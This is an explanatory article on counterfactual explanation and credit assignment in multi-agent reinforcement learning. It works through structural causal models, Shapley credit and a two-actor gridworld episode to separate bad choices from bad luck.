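# Counterfactual Explanation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Outcomes under Stochastic Penalties and Shared Rewards

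## What does a counterfactual explanation of a team's result consist of?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, or agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, often as a team that shares one reward. A counterfactual explanation of a team's result compares one recorded run, or episode, with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently while the chance events stayed the same. The explanation usually gives the amount by which the result would have changed for a particular action or agent.

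Interest in these explanations comes largely from settings where somebody has to account for a failure. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI system who together treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one episode, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. Such an estimate requires a model of how decisions lead to results and some way of holding luck fixed, both of which can be shown in a single-step example.

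### The decision process

The standard model of one agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability with which it picks each action in each state. Its return is the total reward over the episode:

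Y = R(1) + γ·R(2) + γ²·R(3) + …

γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described the multi-agent form as a general model for agents that plan together. Each of n agents picks its own action, and the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) now settles the probabilities of the next state, T(s′ | s, **a**). In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, the agents see the same state and choose independently, so the joint policy is a product:

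π(**a** | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

Under a shared reward, every agent receives the same score regardless of its contribution. A stochastic penalty is a deduction of random size that applies when an agent enters a given state or takes a given action. The same researchers built a gridworld in which two agents deliver objects across a board of cells. The penalty for stepping on a pink cell is 30, 50 or 70 points with equal probability, but much smaller if the agent is carrying a pink object.

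Suppose two robots must each carry a parcel across a yard, and each can either cut through a restricted strip or go round it. The deliveries earn the team 20 points. The team loses 3 points for the extra time if robot 1 goes round and 5 points if robot 2 does, because robot 2's detour is longer. An inspector is on duty one day in ten and fines the team 10 points if one robot is in the strip or 30 points if both are. The robots choose their routes at the same moment and cannot see whether the inspector is there.

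| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Score, no inspector | Score, inspector | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuts through | cuts through | 20 | −10 | 17 |
| goes round | cuts through | 17 | 7 | 16 |
| cuts through | goes round | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| goes round | goes round | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A team that wants the best average result will send both robots through the strip. Suppose it does, the inspector is on duty, and the team ends the day with −10. Did robot 1 choose badly?

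### Luck as a variable

The decision process alone cannot answer this. It gives the chance of a fine for each joint action, but it has no place for the luck of this particular day, which is what the comparison must hold fixed. A structural causal model supplies that place. It is a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of a noise term, an unobserved random input that carries all the chance. Once the noise terms have values, everything else follows. For a multi-agent Markov decision process the equations are

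S(t+1) = f( S(t), **A**(t), U(t+1) )

Aᵢ(t) = gᵢ( S(t), Wᵢ(t) )

with one noise term U for each change of state and one noise term W for each agent's choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues need no separate equation for rewards because they count the reward as part of the state: the score that the team has just received is one more entry in the description of where things stand, and the noise that settles the next state settles the size of the penalty too. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give the reward its own equation and its own noise term, which is a matter of bookkeeping.

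Any such process has a representation of this kind. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, proved it for a single agent that sees its state only in part, and Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, noted that the result extends directly to several agents. The construction is simple. Let U be a number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and cut that interval into pieces whose lengths equal the probabilities of the possible next states. The piece in which U lands decides what happens. In the yard, let the inspector be on duty whenever U is 0.1 or less. The score is then a fixed function of the two actions and U, and over many days it reproduces the table. (Other causal models would reproduce the same table and disagree about particular days, so the choice of this one is an assumption.)

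With the equations in hand, the counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the noise from the record. Before the day begins, U could be anything between 0 and 1. Two robots were in the strip and the score was −10, which is possible only if the inspector was on duty, so U must have been 0.1 or less. In general, abduction replaces the prior distribution P(U) with the posterior P(U | episode).

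The action step replaces the equation that produced robot 1's choice with "goes round" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the equation for robot 2. This differs from discovering that robot 1 really went round that day. Such a discovery would suggest that the log was wrong somewhere, since a team with one robot in the strip cannot score −10. Replacing the equation creates no such conflict, and the inference about the inspector still holds.

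Prediction means solving the altered equations with the inferred noise. The deliveries earn 20 points, the detour subtracts 3, and the inspector finds one robot and deducts 10, so the team would have scored 7.

In this episode, the record is enough to determine U, but often it is not. If both robots had gone round, the team would have scored 12 with or without an inspector, so we would learn nothing about U from the episode. The posterior would equal the prior, and the answer to "what if robot 1 had cut through?" would be an average over both possibilities, 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14. Counterfactual answers are therefore expectations in general, even for a single episode.

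### Two effects of the same action

Write Y(a) for the return when an intervention sets the agent's action to a. If a is the action that the agent took and a′ the alternative, then

average effect = E[ Y(a′) ] − E[ Y(a) ]

total counterfactual effect = E[ Y(a′) | episode ] − Y observed

The average effect averages over all possible luck, as judged before the episode, whereas the total counterfactual effect uses only luck consistent with what happened. For robot 1, with robot 2 cutting through in either case, going round has an average effect of 16 − 17 = −1 and a total counterfactual effect of 7 − (−10) = +17. Going round is therefore worse on average, but it would have been much better in this episode.

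The two numbers are consistent because they measure different things. We need the average effect to decide which way to send the robot tomorrow, and the other number to explain how today's −10 came about. Pearl makes the same distinction between prospective and retrospective counterfactuals. He points out that a randomized experiment can in principle measure an average effect, but nobody can treat the same patient both with and without a drug to see whether the drug caused the recovery. Retrospective quantities therefore depend more on the model.

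The two effects are still connected. Buesing and colleagues proved that if the causal model is correct, the average of the counterfactual predictions over the episodes it generates equals the ordinary prediction for the intervention. In the yard example, there is no inspector on nine days in ten, and going round would have lost the team 3 points. On the tenth day it would have gained 17. The mean is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 17 = −1, which is the average effect. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used the same relation to work from the average back to individual episodes. They split the expected difference between an existing policy and a proposed one by episode, to find where the proposed policy would have done better or worse.

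A large effect in one bad episode is therefore a poor reason to change a policy. An engineer who looked only at days with fines would find an effect of +17 every time and send robot 1 round the strip from then on, which would lower the team's average from 17 to 16.

### Dividing an effect among agents

If both robots had gone round, the team would have scored 12, an improvement of 22. If only robot 1 had gone round, the score would have improved by 17, and if only robot 2 had, by 15. These two improvements add up to 32, which is 10 more than the improvement from both robots going round. The sum is too high because the first robot to leave the strip reduces the fine by 20 points and the second by only 10, but each single-robot figure counts the 20-point reduction.

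The most common remedy is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. In his later account, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lets the players join in a random order, all orders being equally likely, and gives each player the average of what it adds to those already present. With v(S) for what a group S is worth, player i receives

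φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The fraction is simply the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the yard, let v(S) be the improvement if the robots in S had gone round, so that v is 0 for nobody, 17 for robot 1, 15 for robot 2 and 22 for both. If robot 1 comes first it adds 17, and robot 2 then adds 5. If robot 2 comes first it adds 15, and robot 1 then adds 7. The averages are

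φ₁ = (17 + 7) / 2 = 12

φ₂ = (15 + 5) / 2 = 10

and they sum to 22. That the shares exhaust the total is the property known as efficiency. The rule also treats equals equally: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share. A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Require in addition that the shares for two games played together be the sum of the shares for each, and no other rule is left. Shapley illustrates the outcome with gloves, where a matched pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. One owner of a left glove and one owner of a right glove get 50 cents each. If a second right glove turns up, the left-hand owner's share rises to about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents apiece.

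The formula does not specify who the players are or what they are compared with. Li and colleagues treat the successive actions of a single agent as the players. They also subtract the counterfactual return from the observed return, the reverse of the order above, so that helpful actions get positive numbers; the robots above would then get −12 and −10. Their experiment with a small gridworld shows that credit for the same episode depends on the comparison, so a share of credit means little unless the comparison is known. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which it does in 13 steps. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the agent is compared with one that acts at random, since a mistake at any step would have made the attempt fail. If the comparison is instead an agent that can only walk the shortest path, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because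 that agent would have taken them too.

### Three uses of the word "credit"

Much of this mathematics grew out of the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which of many decisions to reinforce after a success. There, credit is a training signal that an algorithm feeds back to the agent, and a good signal helps the agent learn a good policy quickly. Credit can also explain a single episode, and a good explanation correctly describes how that result arose. People also use credit and blame to judge responsibility, which concerns what an agent ought to have done.

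A correct counterfactual explanation need not speed up training, and success in training does not show that an explanation is correct. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares two ways of training a group of agents that each handle one region of a medical image and pass their findings to a further agent, which combines them. In one version, all the agents receive the score of the finished report. In the other, each regional agent receives a counterfactual reward based on removing its contribution. The counterfactual version scored slightly worse on clinical measures despite seeming better informed, apparently because the individual rewards were noisy. This result comes from one short task and may not hold in general. Li and colleagues, by contrast, use a single set of Shapley values both to explain and to train, and they prove that replacing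 the original rewards with those values leaves the best policy unchanged.

Assigning responsibility for a result is a bigger step beyond explaining it. Robot 1's decision made a difference of 17 points, but the robot could not have known about the inspector and chose what was best on average. In formal accounts, blame therefore depends on what each agent could have foreseen as well as what its action changed. An action's effect can also be misleading when there are several agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that, in the medical setting, a different recommendation from the AI may show a large effect only because it would have provoked a different response from the clinician, not because the recommended treatment was better for the patient.

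The yard example avoids that problem because the robots move only once, all at the same time. It is also easier because the inspector's presence can be inferred from the score, and a single random event determines the outcome of every alternative. In a longer episode, changing an action alters what the teammates see and do next. A single score has to reflect every agent's contribution. The altered run may also pass through places the recorded agents never went, so the logs don't contain the penalties they would have received there. The question is how these calculations change when there are several agents, one reward and random penalties, and how far anyone can trust the resulting credit and blame.

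## How is a bad choice told apart from bad luck when there is only one agent?

A lone agent's return depends only on its own actions and on chance, so the single-agent case is a natural baseline for teams. Even in this case, many established methods confuse the effects of actions with those of chance. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small decision process called SkillLuck.

The agent makes a long series of choices between action 0 and action 1. The first choice puts it on either the skill branch or the luck branch. On the skill branch, the agent earns 1 point if its last action is 1 and nothing if it is 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip decides whether it earns the point, regardless of its last action. The actions between the first and last have no effect on either branch.

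Suppose an agent choosing at random takes the skill branch, ends with action 1 and earns the point. Its first and last actions both deserve credit. If it takes the luck branch and the coin comes up in its favour, the last action deserves no credit. The first action should also get less credit than it would on the skill branch, where it let the agent secure the point by its own choice.

### Why correlation and hindsight fall short

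Reinforcement learning usually measures an action by its advantage, the average return after taking it minus the average return from the same state under the agent's policy. For an agent that chooses at random, each branch of SkillLuck has an average return of half a point, so the first action has an advantage of zero either way. The advantage is correctly zero for the last action on the luck branch, but for the first action it averages over the later choice that makes the skill branch worth taking. Methods that discount rewards over time also give more credit to an action close to the reward than to a distant one, whatever its effect. Li and colleagues compare this to crediting a good grade to turning over the returned exam paper instead of to studying.

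Other methods learn from correlations in recorded episodes. RUDDER (2019) trains a network to predict the total return from the episode so far and credits each step with the change in the prediction. But the prediction also rises when a coin lands well, so RUDDER can credit the action at that step for the coin's result.

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how probable an action looks once the outcome is known with how probable it was under the policy:

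P( action | state, outcome ) / π( action | state )

A ratio above 1 counts in the action's favour. In SkillLuck, half of the random agent's wins come from each branch, so a win is no evidence of which branch the agent took, and the ratio for the first action is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 on both. Conditioning on the final state instead of the return doesn't help, because both branches end in the same observation. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to judging each action in isolation. The first action on the skill branch is valuable because of what the agent can do later, and a ratio for one action cannot capture how it combines with later actions.

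### Replaying the episode with some actions replaced

Li and colleagues' alternative is the counterfactual Shapley value. It comes from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which seeks to define what it means to explain why an outcome occurred. The formula is the same one that divided the fine between the two robots, but the players are now the actions of a single episode. It needs a value f(Z) for every group Z of actions, which is the average amount the return would have fallen if those actions had been replaced.

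To find f(Z), a simulator replays the episode from its first state. At each step in Z, it draws the action from a baseline policy, which represents what the agent might have done instead. At the remaining steps, it repeats the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. If the replay has reached a different state, there is no recorded action to repeat, so the simulator draws one from the agent's own policy.

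The simulator likewise reuses the recorded reward and next state when both state and action match the record, and otherwise draws new ones. If a replay leaves the recorded path and comes back to it by chance, the reuse resumes. f(Z) is the recorded return minus the average return of the replays.

For the random agent that won on the skill branch, with random choice as the baseline too, the values are as follows.

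| Actions replaced | Average return of the replay | f(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| first | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first and last | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.75 arises because half of the replays take the skill branch again, where the recorded last action still earns the point, and the other half take the luck branch and average 0.5. Averaging over the two orders of joining gives

φ(first) = (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125

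φ(last) = (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

The two shares add up to 0.5, the difference between the point earned and the half point that a random agent would average. The actions in between get nothing. On the luck branch, the first and last actions both get zero when averaged over the two coin outcomes. The first action therefore gets a larger share on the skill branch than on the luck branch, as it should.

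However, if a replay changes the last action, the action no longer matches the record, so the simulator tosses the coin again. The last action then gets about 0.19 points of credit if the coin originally landed well, and the same amount of blame if it landed badly, even though it could not influence the toss. These errors cancel over many training episodes but remain in the explanation of a single episode. A causal model in which the toss did not depend on the action would avoid them. The redraw rule is only one of several assumptions about luck that fit the same probabilities.

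With 100 actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups, so Li and colleagues sample them. Each replay updates the estimates for all the actions at once, with different weights. They more often sample groups with very few actions or nearly all of them, because those have the largest weights in the Shapley formula.

### Four conditions on causal credit

Following Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues require four things of a rule for causal credit. It must give no credit to an action that made no causal difference (causal admissibility) and some credit to one that did (causal power). If two actions have equal effects, it must give more credit to the one whose alternative was more probable under the baseline policy (causal normality), so an agent gets little credit for avoiding a mistake that the baseline would hardly ever have made. With the baseline fixed, it must give more credit for a larger effect (causal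 effect scaling).

They present a proof that the counterfactual Shapley value meets all four. Admissibility follows directly from the rule that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. The argument for causal power is weaker because it relies on the Shapley average containing at least one nonzero term, but positive and negative terms can cancel. An action that adds a point in one order of joining and subtracts a point in the other gets zero credit, although it mattered in both. Zero credit therefore does not prove that an action was irrelevant.

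The theorem that the best policy stays the same relies on the credits adding up to the recorded return minus the return of a run in which the baseline policy makes every choice. If the baseline is a fixed policy, this subtracts the same expected amount from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies cannot change. During training, though, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline. The agent's average total credit is then zero however well or badly it plays, so the guarantee applies instead to the learning updates. If the comparison run is held fixed, an update that raises the expected total credit also raises the expected return.

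### Does better credit help the agent learn?

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, with these credits and tested the result on a 100-step version of SkillLuck. They added random noise to the reward at every step and ran each condition with 50 random seeds. A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. The comparison included ordinary PPO, the older algorithm REINFORCE and eight methods designed for credit assignment.

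Without noise, several of these methods matched or beat the new one, whose estimates were somewhat imprecise because it used only one replay per episode. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the new method beat all the others. Over 100 rewards, that noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29 points, while the best choices are worth at most 1 point. A replay that stays on the recorded path has the same noise as the record, so the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The cancellation is only partial, since a replay that switches branch at the first step enters states not in the record and draws new noise throughout.

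In a related test with 1,000 runs per condition, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The replay doubled the number of simulation steps per episode, but the new method needed at most a quarter as many episodes to learn.

The saving was smaller in a third task, where the agent had to make an unbroken series of correct choices but could collect smaller rewards by stopping early. All the other methods had collapsed by the time the series was 15 steps long. The new method worked on longer series, provided that it also revisited episodes with large credits more often, but it used 16 replays per episode and had no advantage in total simulation. All these tasks are small and artificial, and the method needs a simulator that can return to a recorded state,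 which few real environments offer.

### Credit compared with what?

In the key-and-door gridworld, which steps get credit depends on the baseline policy. With the random baseline, credit tapers off once the door is open, because a random agent is more likely to reach the goal by accident as it gets closer. With the baseline that only walks the shortest path, the steps that this baseline could not have reproduced share the credit equally. Under either baseline, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, although the agent gets no immediate reward for picking up the key.

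The choice of baseline should depend on the question. A random baseline measures how much the agent's competence contributed. A fixed reference policy, such as last year's controller, measures the agent's improvement over that policy. Using the agent's own policy as the baseline shows whether a particular action mattered, given what the agent usually does. This is useful in training, when the agent still varies its behaviour, but it can't explain the failure of a fully trained agent that always takes the same action in a given situation. The replacement actions would be identical to the recorded ones, so every replay would reproduce the record and all the credits would be zero.

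Some explanations vary the situation instead of the action. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a state in which the agent would have chosen differently, preferring states that are few steps away and that lead to the desired choice with high probability. This explains why the agent made a decision, but not how the decision affected the result.

### Learning to edit a recorded episode

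Researchers have tried for several years to hold luck fixed during training. Buesing and colleagues, who proved that such decision processes have a causal representation, also used it to improve policies. They inferred the luck behind logged episodes and simulated other policies under the same luck, assuming that the environment's mechanisms were known. Mesnard and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), avoided simulation. They trained a network to summarise what happened after an action while keeping the summary free of information about the action. The summary serves as a proxy for luck, so subtracting the return it predicts leaves the part of the return due to the action.

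In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) learn the simulator itself. An ordinary world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their counterfactual world model also receives a recorded transition, and predicts what would have followed a different action under the same luck. They compare this to editing a picture rather than generating one. Unlike Li and colleagues' simulator, their model carries over the luck of each step even after the altered run has diverged from the recorded one.

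Editing a recording is easier when it already contains the part of the world that is hard to predict. In a game with random obstacles, an editing model can copy the obstacles from the recording and only has to work out where the player would be. An ordinary model also has to learn which obstacles appear and how often. But the recording doesn't contain the result of a gamble the agent declined, so the editing model can only give a distribution over what would have happened.

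Kim and colleagues make the comparison precise. Suppose the training data consist of N pairs of transitions, each pair sharing the same luck, and one of |Ω| candidate models is exactly right. The expected error of the counterfactual model, on a standard scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between probability distributions, is then at most

(1 + log |Ω|) / N

however complicated the luck is. An ordinary model has to learn the distribution of the luck, so its error in the worst case is at least the error of estimating that distribution. There are two conditions under which the counterfactual model is sure to have the better guarantee:

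- The luck that the record reveals can take many values, at least 34(i + 1)(1 + log |Ω|) at step i (counting from 0), and N is at least 34(1 + log |Ω|). With 1,000 candidate models, both thresholds are about 269 at the first step.
- Luck moves the next state much further than the action does. If A limits the effect of changing the action and E is the distance between the results of two different pieces of luck, the condition is E² > 48A²(3i + 4)(1 + log |Ω|).

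Both conditions compare worst cases over unknown distributions of luck, so an ordinary model may do better than its guarantee in a particular environment.

To train an agent, Kim and colleagues compare the return of a recorded episode with the returns of several edited versions. In one single-step task, the agent picks a whole number from −10 to 10, and the environment adds a random shift to it before calculating the reward. When the shift had a standard deviation of 60, using the same shift for the recorded and edited episodes reduced the variance of the learning updates by a factor of about 45 compared with independent simulations. When learned models replaced the true simulator, the ordinary model's average error in the updates was larger than the updates themselves, while the counterfactual model's was below 1% of their size.

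Pairs with identical luck are rarely available outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, on recordings of a modified version of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game. Running the model backwards from a recorded frame recovers the noise that would have produced it, and running it forwards with a different action produces the edited frame. Across 15 training runs, agents that learned with the edited episodes hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, against 7.9% with an ordinary world model. The 7.9% average varied greatly from run to run, so a few failed runs may explain much of the gap. Ordinary PPO, which uses no world model, hit 3.3% of obstacles.

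The approach can also make learning worse. Kim and colleagues built a task in which chance only determined which of two actions was better. Sharing the luck multiplied the variance of the updates by 3.45, because there was no common luck to cancel. It helped only once they added enough luck that affected both actions equally. Random penalties can combine both kinds of luck. In the yard, with robot 2 in the strip, the team loses 10 points in an inspection even if robot 1 goes round, and another 20 if it cuts through.

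These results are weaker evidence about explanation than about training. Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is correct under any causal model that reproduces the environment's probabilities, and that the choice of model affects only the variance. An agent can therefore learn well from edited episodes that differ from what would have happened on that occasion. In the dinosaur game, the noise recovered from a frame also contained information about the recorded action, not just luck. A classifier could identify the action from the noise with 98% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The edited frames did not measurably reveal the recorded action, so this may have done little harm there.

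### What a lone agent leaves out

All these methods assume a single decision-maker. When a replay leaves the recorded path, the agent whose action is in question makes all the later choices, following a single policy. The reward is that agent's own, and no other agent reacts to the changed state. Kim and colleagues tested their models on agents that share a reward, but those agents each move once and simultaneously, so each can treat its teammates' choices as part of its luck. In a longer episode, a teammate that faces a different state may take another route, and may incur a penalty that no agent incurred in the record.

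## Would a different choice by one agent have helped the team? A worked episode

In the gridworld that Triantafyllou and colleagues built, two actors fetch objects from boxes at the right-hand edge of a board and carry them left to delivery cells. The log of one episode lists every penalty each actor received. We can use this log to calculate by hand how the team would have done if one actor had picked up a different object, even though that actor would then have gone down a corridor that neither actor entered in the episode.

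### The rules of the gridworld

Two boxes each hold two randomly coloured objects. An actor can carry one object and can take only one from its box. The object earns points only at the delivery cell of its own colour. Coloured cells on the way impose stochastic penalties, which are smaller for an actor carrying a matching object. The team's return is the sum of both actors' rewards and penalties.

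A planner chooses which object each actor should fetch and gives instructions such as "pickup pink" or "goto green". The planner is a pre-trained Llama 2 language model with a few examples in its prompt. A reporter sends it information about what is in the boxes and what each actor has picked up. The actors are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to carry out the planner's instructions. Each actor's only inputs are its own instruction, its own position and the colour of its own object. Actor 1 can therefore respond to actor 2 only if the planner gives actor 1 a different instruction.

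These are the rewards that matter for the episode:

| Event | Points | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, per actor | −0.2 | certain |
| Delivering a pink object | +180 | certain |
| Delivering a green object | +150 | certain |
| Pink cell, carrying pink | −5, −15 or −25 | 1/3 each |
| First green cell, carrying green | −5, −10 or −15 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 |
| Second green cell, carrying green | −5, −10 or −15 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
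| Third green cell, carrying green | −5, −10 or −15 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Fourth green cell, carrying green | −5, −10 or −15 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |

Without a matching object, the penalty for a green cell is 30, 40 or 50 points. With a matching object, the average penalty is 15 points for a pink cell and 10 for every green cell, although the green penalties vary more towards the end of the corridor.

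### What happened

Box 1 held a pink and a yellow object, and box 2 held a pink and a green one. The planner told both actors to pick up a pink object and take it to the pink delivery cell, and they did. Each crossed four pink cells on the way.

| Step | Actor 1's penalty | Actor 2's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | none |
| 11 | −25 | none |
| 12 | −15 | −25 |
| 13 | −5 | −25 |
| 14 | none | −25 |
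| 15 | none | −25 |

The actors also paid 0.4 points between them at each of 17 steps, a total of 6.8. (The planner's turns cost nothing.) Actor 1 finished two steps before actor 2 but went on paying 0.2 per step while it waited. The two deliveries earned 360 points, so the return was

360 − 6.8 − 70 − 100 = 183.2

Actor 2 drew the worst possible penalty on all four of its pink cells, which happens once in 81 attempts.

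### The choice as it looked beforehand

At step 3, actor 2 could have disobeyed the planner and picked up the green object. The reporter would have passed this on, and the planner would have sent actor 2 to the green delivery cell instead. That route crosses four green cells and is two steps shorter.

Triantafyllou and colleagues plot the effects of this change on discounted return. The sums here are not theirs. They apply the published reward table and log to the undiscounted return (γ = 1), which makes each term easy to follow. Before the episode, with average penalties for both actors, the two choices were worth

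pink: 360 − 6.8 − 60 − 60 = 233.2

green: 330 − 6.0 − 60 − 40 = 224.0

Switching to green therefore lowers the team's reward by 9.2 points on average. It loses 30 points on delivery and saves 0.8 on steps, so it helps the team only if actor 2's penalties are more than 29.2 points higher in the pink corridor than in the green one. On average, they are 20 points higher.

### Carrying actor 2's luck into the green corridor

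The total counterfactual effect replaces the average penalties with ones that reflect the luck of this episode. The planner gives Actor 1 the same instructions in either case, so Actor 1 takes the same route and incurs the same 70 points in penalties. Actor 2 would have been on different cells, so its penalties on the green cells have to be worked out from its luck on the pink ones.

Triantafyllou and colleagues give a rule for this in *Agent-Specific Effects*. As in the yard, luck is a number U between 0 and 1, and each possible result takes up a piece of that interval as long as its probability. The pieces must run from the worst penalty to the best on every cell, so that a lower U never gives a better result. This assumption is called noise monotonicity. It holds in the gridworld because the researchers built the penalties that way.

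At step 12, actor 2 paid 25 points on a pink cell. That is the worst of three equally likely penalties, so U was at most 1/3. With the green object, actor 2 would have been on the second green cell at that moment. There, a U of up to 0.2 costs 15 points and a U between 0.2 and 0.8 costs 10. Since U was somewhere between 0 and 1/3, the chance of the 15-point penalty is 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6, and the expected penalty is

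0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × (−10) = −13

The mildest penalty, 5 points, would have required a U above 0.8, which the record rules out. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.75 for the 15-point penalty at step 13 and 0.9 at step 14.

We can't infer actor 2's luck at step 11 from the log, because it was still on a blank cell and received only the fixed step penalty. Its expected penalty on the first green cell is therefore the ordinary average of −10. We can infer from the log that actor 2 had bad luck at step 15, but by then it would have left the green corridor and received no green-cell penalty.

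| Step | Penalty in the log | Expected penalty with green | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | none | −10 | −10 |
| 12 | −25 | −13 | +12 |
| 13 | −25 | −13.75 | +11.25 |
| 14 | −25 | −14.5 | +10.5 |
| 15 | −25 | none | +25 |
| Total | −100 | −51.25 | +48.75 |

The expected return with the green object is

330 − 6.0 − 70 − 51.25 = 202.75

and the total counterfactual effect is 202.75 − 183.2 = **+19.55**.

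The log does not fully determine actor 2's luck, so 202.75 is an average over several possible returns. These run from 194 to 219 in steps of 5, and there is about a 75% chance that the return would have been 199 or 204. Even the lowest, 194, is 10.8 points better than the actual result, so under this model of luck the green object would certainly have helped.

### A check against the published replays

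Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate such effects by replaying the episode under 100 sets of random outcomes consistent with the log and averaging the results. Here, a single replay's return has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so an average over 100 should be accurate to about half a point. For the gridworld, they also computed the exact effects, which fell within the standard errors of their estimates.

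They print two of the replays in full. In one, they forced actor 2 to pick up green, and the team scored 199.0. Actor 2 paid 10, 15, 15 and 15 points in the green corridor. In the other, they changed the planner's instruction at step 2 from pink to green, and actor 2 obeyed. The actors then made exactly the same moves as in the first replay, but actor 2 paid 10, 10, 10 and 15 points and the team scored 209.0. Both returns are among the possible values above and they lie on either side of 202.75. The 10-point gap between them comes entirely from the luck that the log leaves open, and the total counterfactual effect is the same for both changes. (One of actor 1's rewards in the first replay appears as −15.5, but the totals add up only if it is −15.2.)

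### Whose luck stays the same?

Besides the ranking rule, the calculation relies on two assumptions about luck. One is that each actor has its own luck at each time step. The general model allows this because its noise term for each change of state can consist of two independent numbers, one per actor. The log also supports it. At steps 12 and 13, both actors were on pink cells with pink objects but received different penalties, which a single shared draw could not have produced under the ranking rule.

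Because luck is tied to the time step, bad luck on a pink cell is also evidence about a green one. If each cell had its own luck, the log would contain no information about the green corridor, and the answer would change.

The other assumption is that actor 1's luck stays the same. The first version of *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives an example of what happens without this assumption. It uses a different episode, in which the team scored 213.2. Actor 2 again drew −25 four times, but actor 1's penalties came to only 40 points. When actor 2 picked up green, the team scored 239.0 in one replay and 199.0 in another. Compared with the recorded score, the first replay suggests that picking up green would have gained the team 25.8 points, while the second suggests a loss of 14.2.

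Actor 2 made the same moves and received the same penalties in both replays. The replays differ in actor 1's penalties, which stayed at 40 points in the first but rose to 80 in the second, although actor 1 walked the same route. Actor 2's choice did not influence those random draws, so the extra 40 points should not count toward the choice's effect. In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues published in 2025, both replays keep actor 1's recorded penalties.

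If actor 1's luck is held fixed, its penalties appear in both the recorded and the alternative return and cancel out. The expected effect of picking green in the earlier episode is therefore also +19.55, even though the team's score was 30 points higher in that episode. The cancellation is easy to see because the log lists each actor's penalties separately. If the log recorded only the team's total at each step, we would also have to infer which actor incurred which penalties.

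### Where the gain comes from

The 19.55 points consist of three changes in the team's rewards:

| Source | Change |
|---|---|
| Delivery | −30 |
| Step costs | +0.8 |
| Actor 2's penalties | +48.75 |
| Total | +19.55 |

Half of the saving on step costs belongs to actor 1, which would have spent two fewer steps waiting. This is the only way actor 2's choice changes actor 1's own rewards. Delivery and step costs are the same as in the calculation made beforehand, so the change from a loss of 9.2 to a gain of 19.55 comes entirely from the penalties. Using the log, the expected saving on penalties is 48.75 points instead of 20.

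This breaks the effect down by type of reward. Separating the part that came through the actors' later moves from the part that came through the environment's response to the object being carried would take further counterfactual runs.

### Was picking up pink a mistake?

Choosing pink was not a mistake judged by the average return, which the team was trying to maximise. Pink was worth 9.2 points more than green on average, and the planner had no access to the actual penalties in advance. The choice still contributed to the poor score, since green would have gained the team 19.55 points with the same luck. As with robot 1 in the yard, whether the choice was a mistake and whether it lost the team points have different answers.

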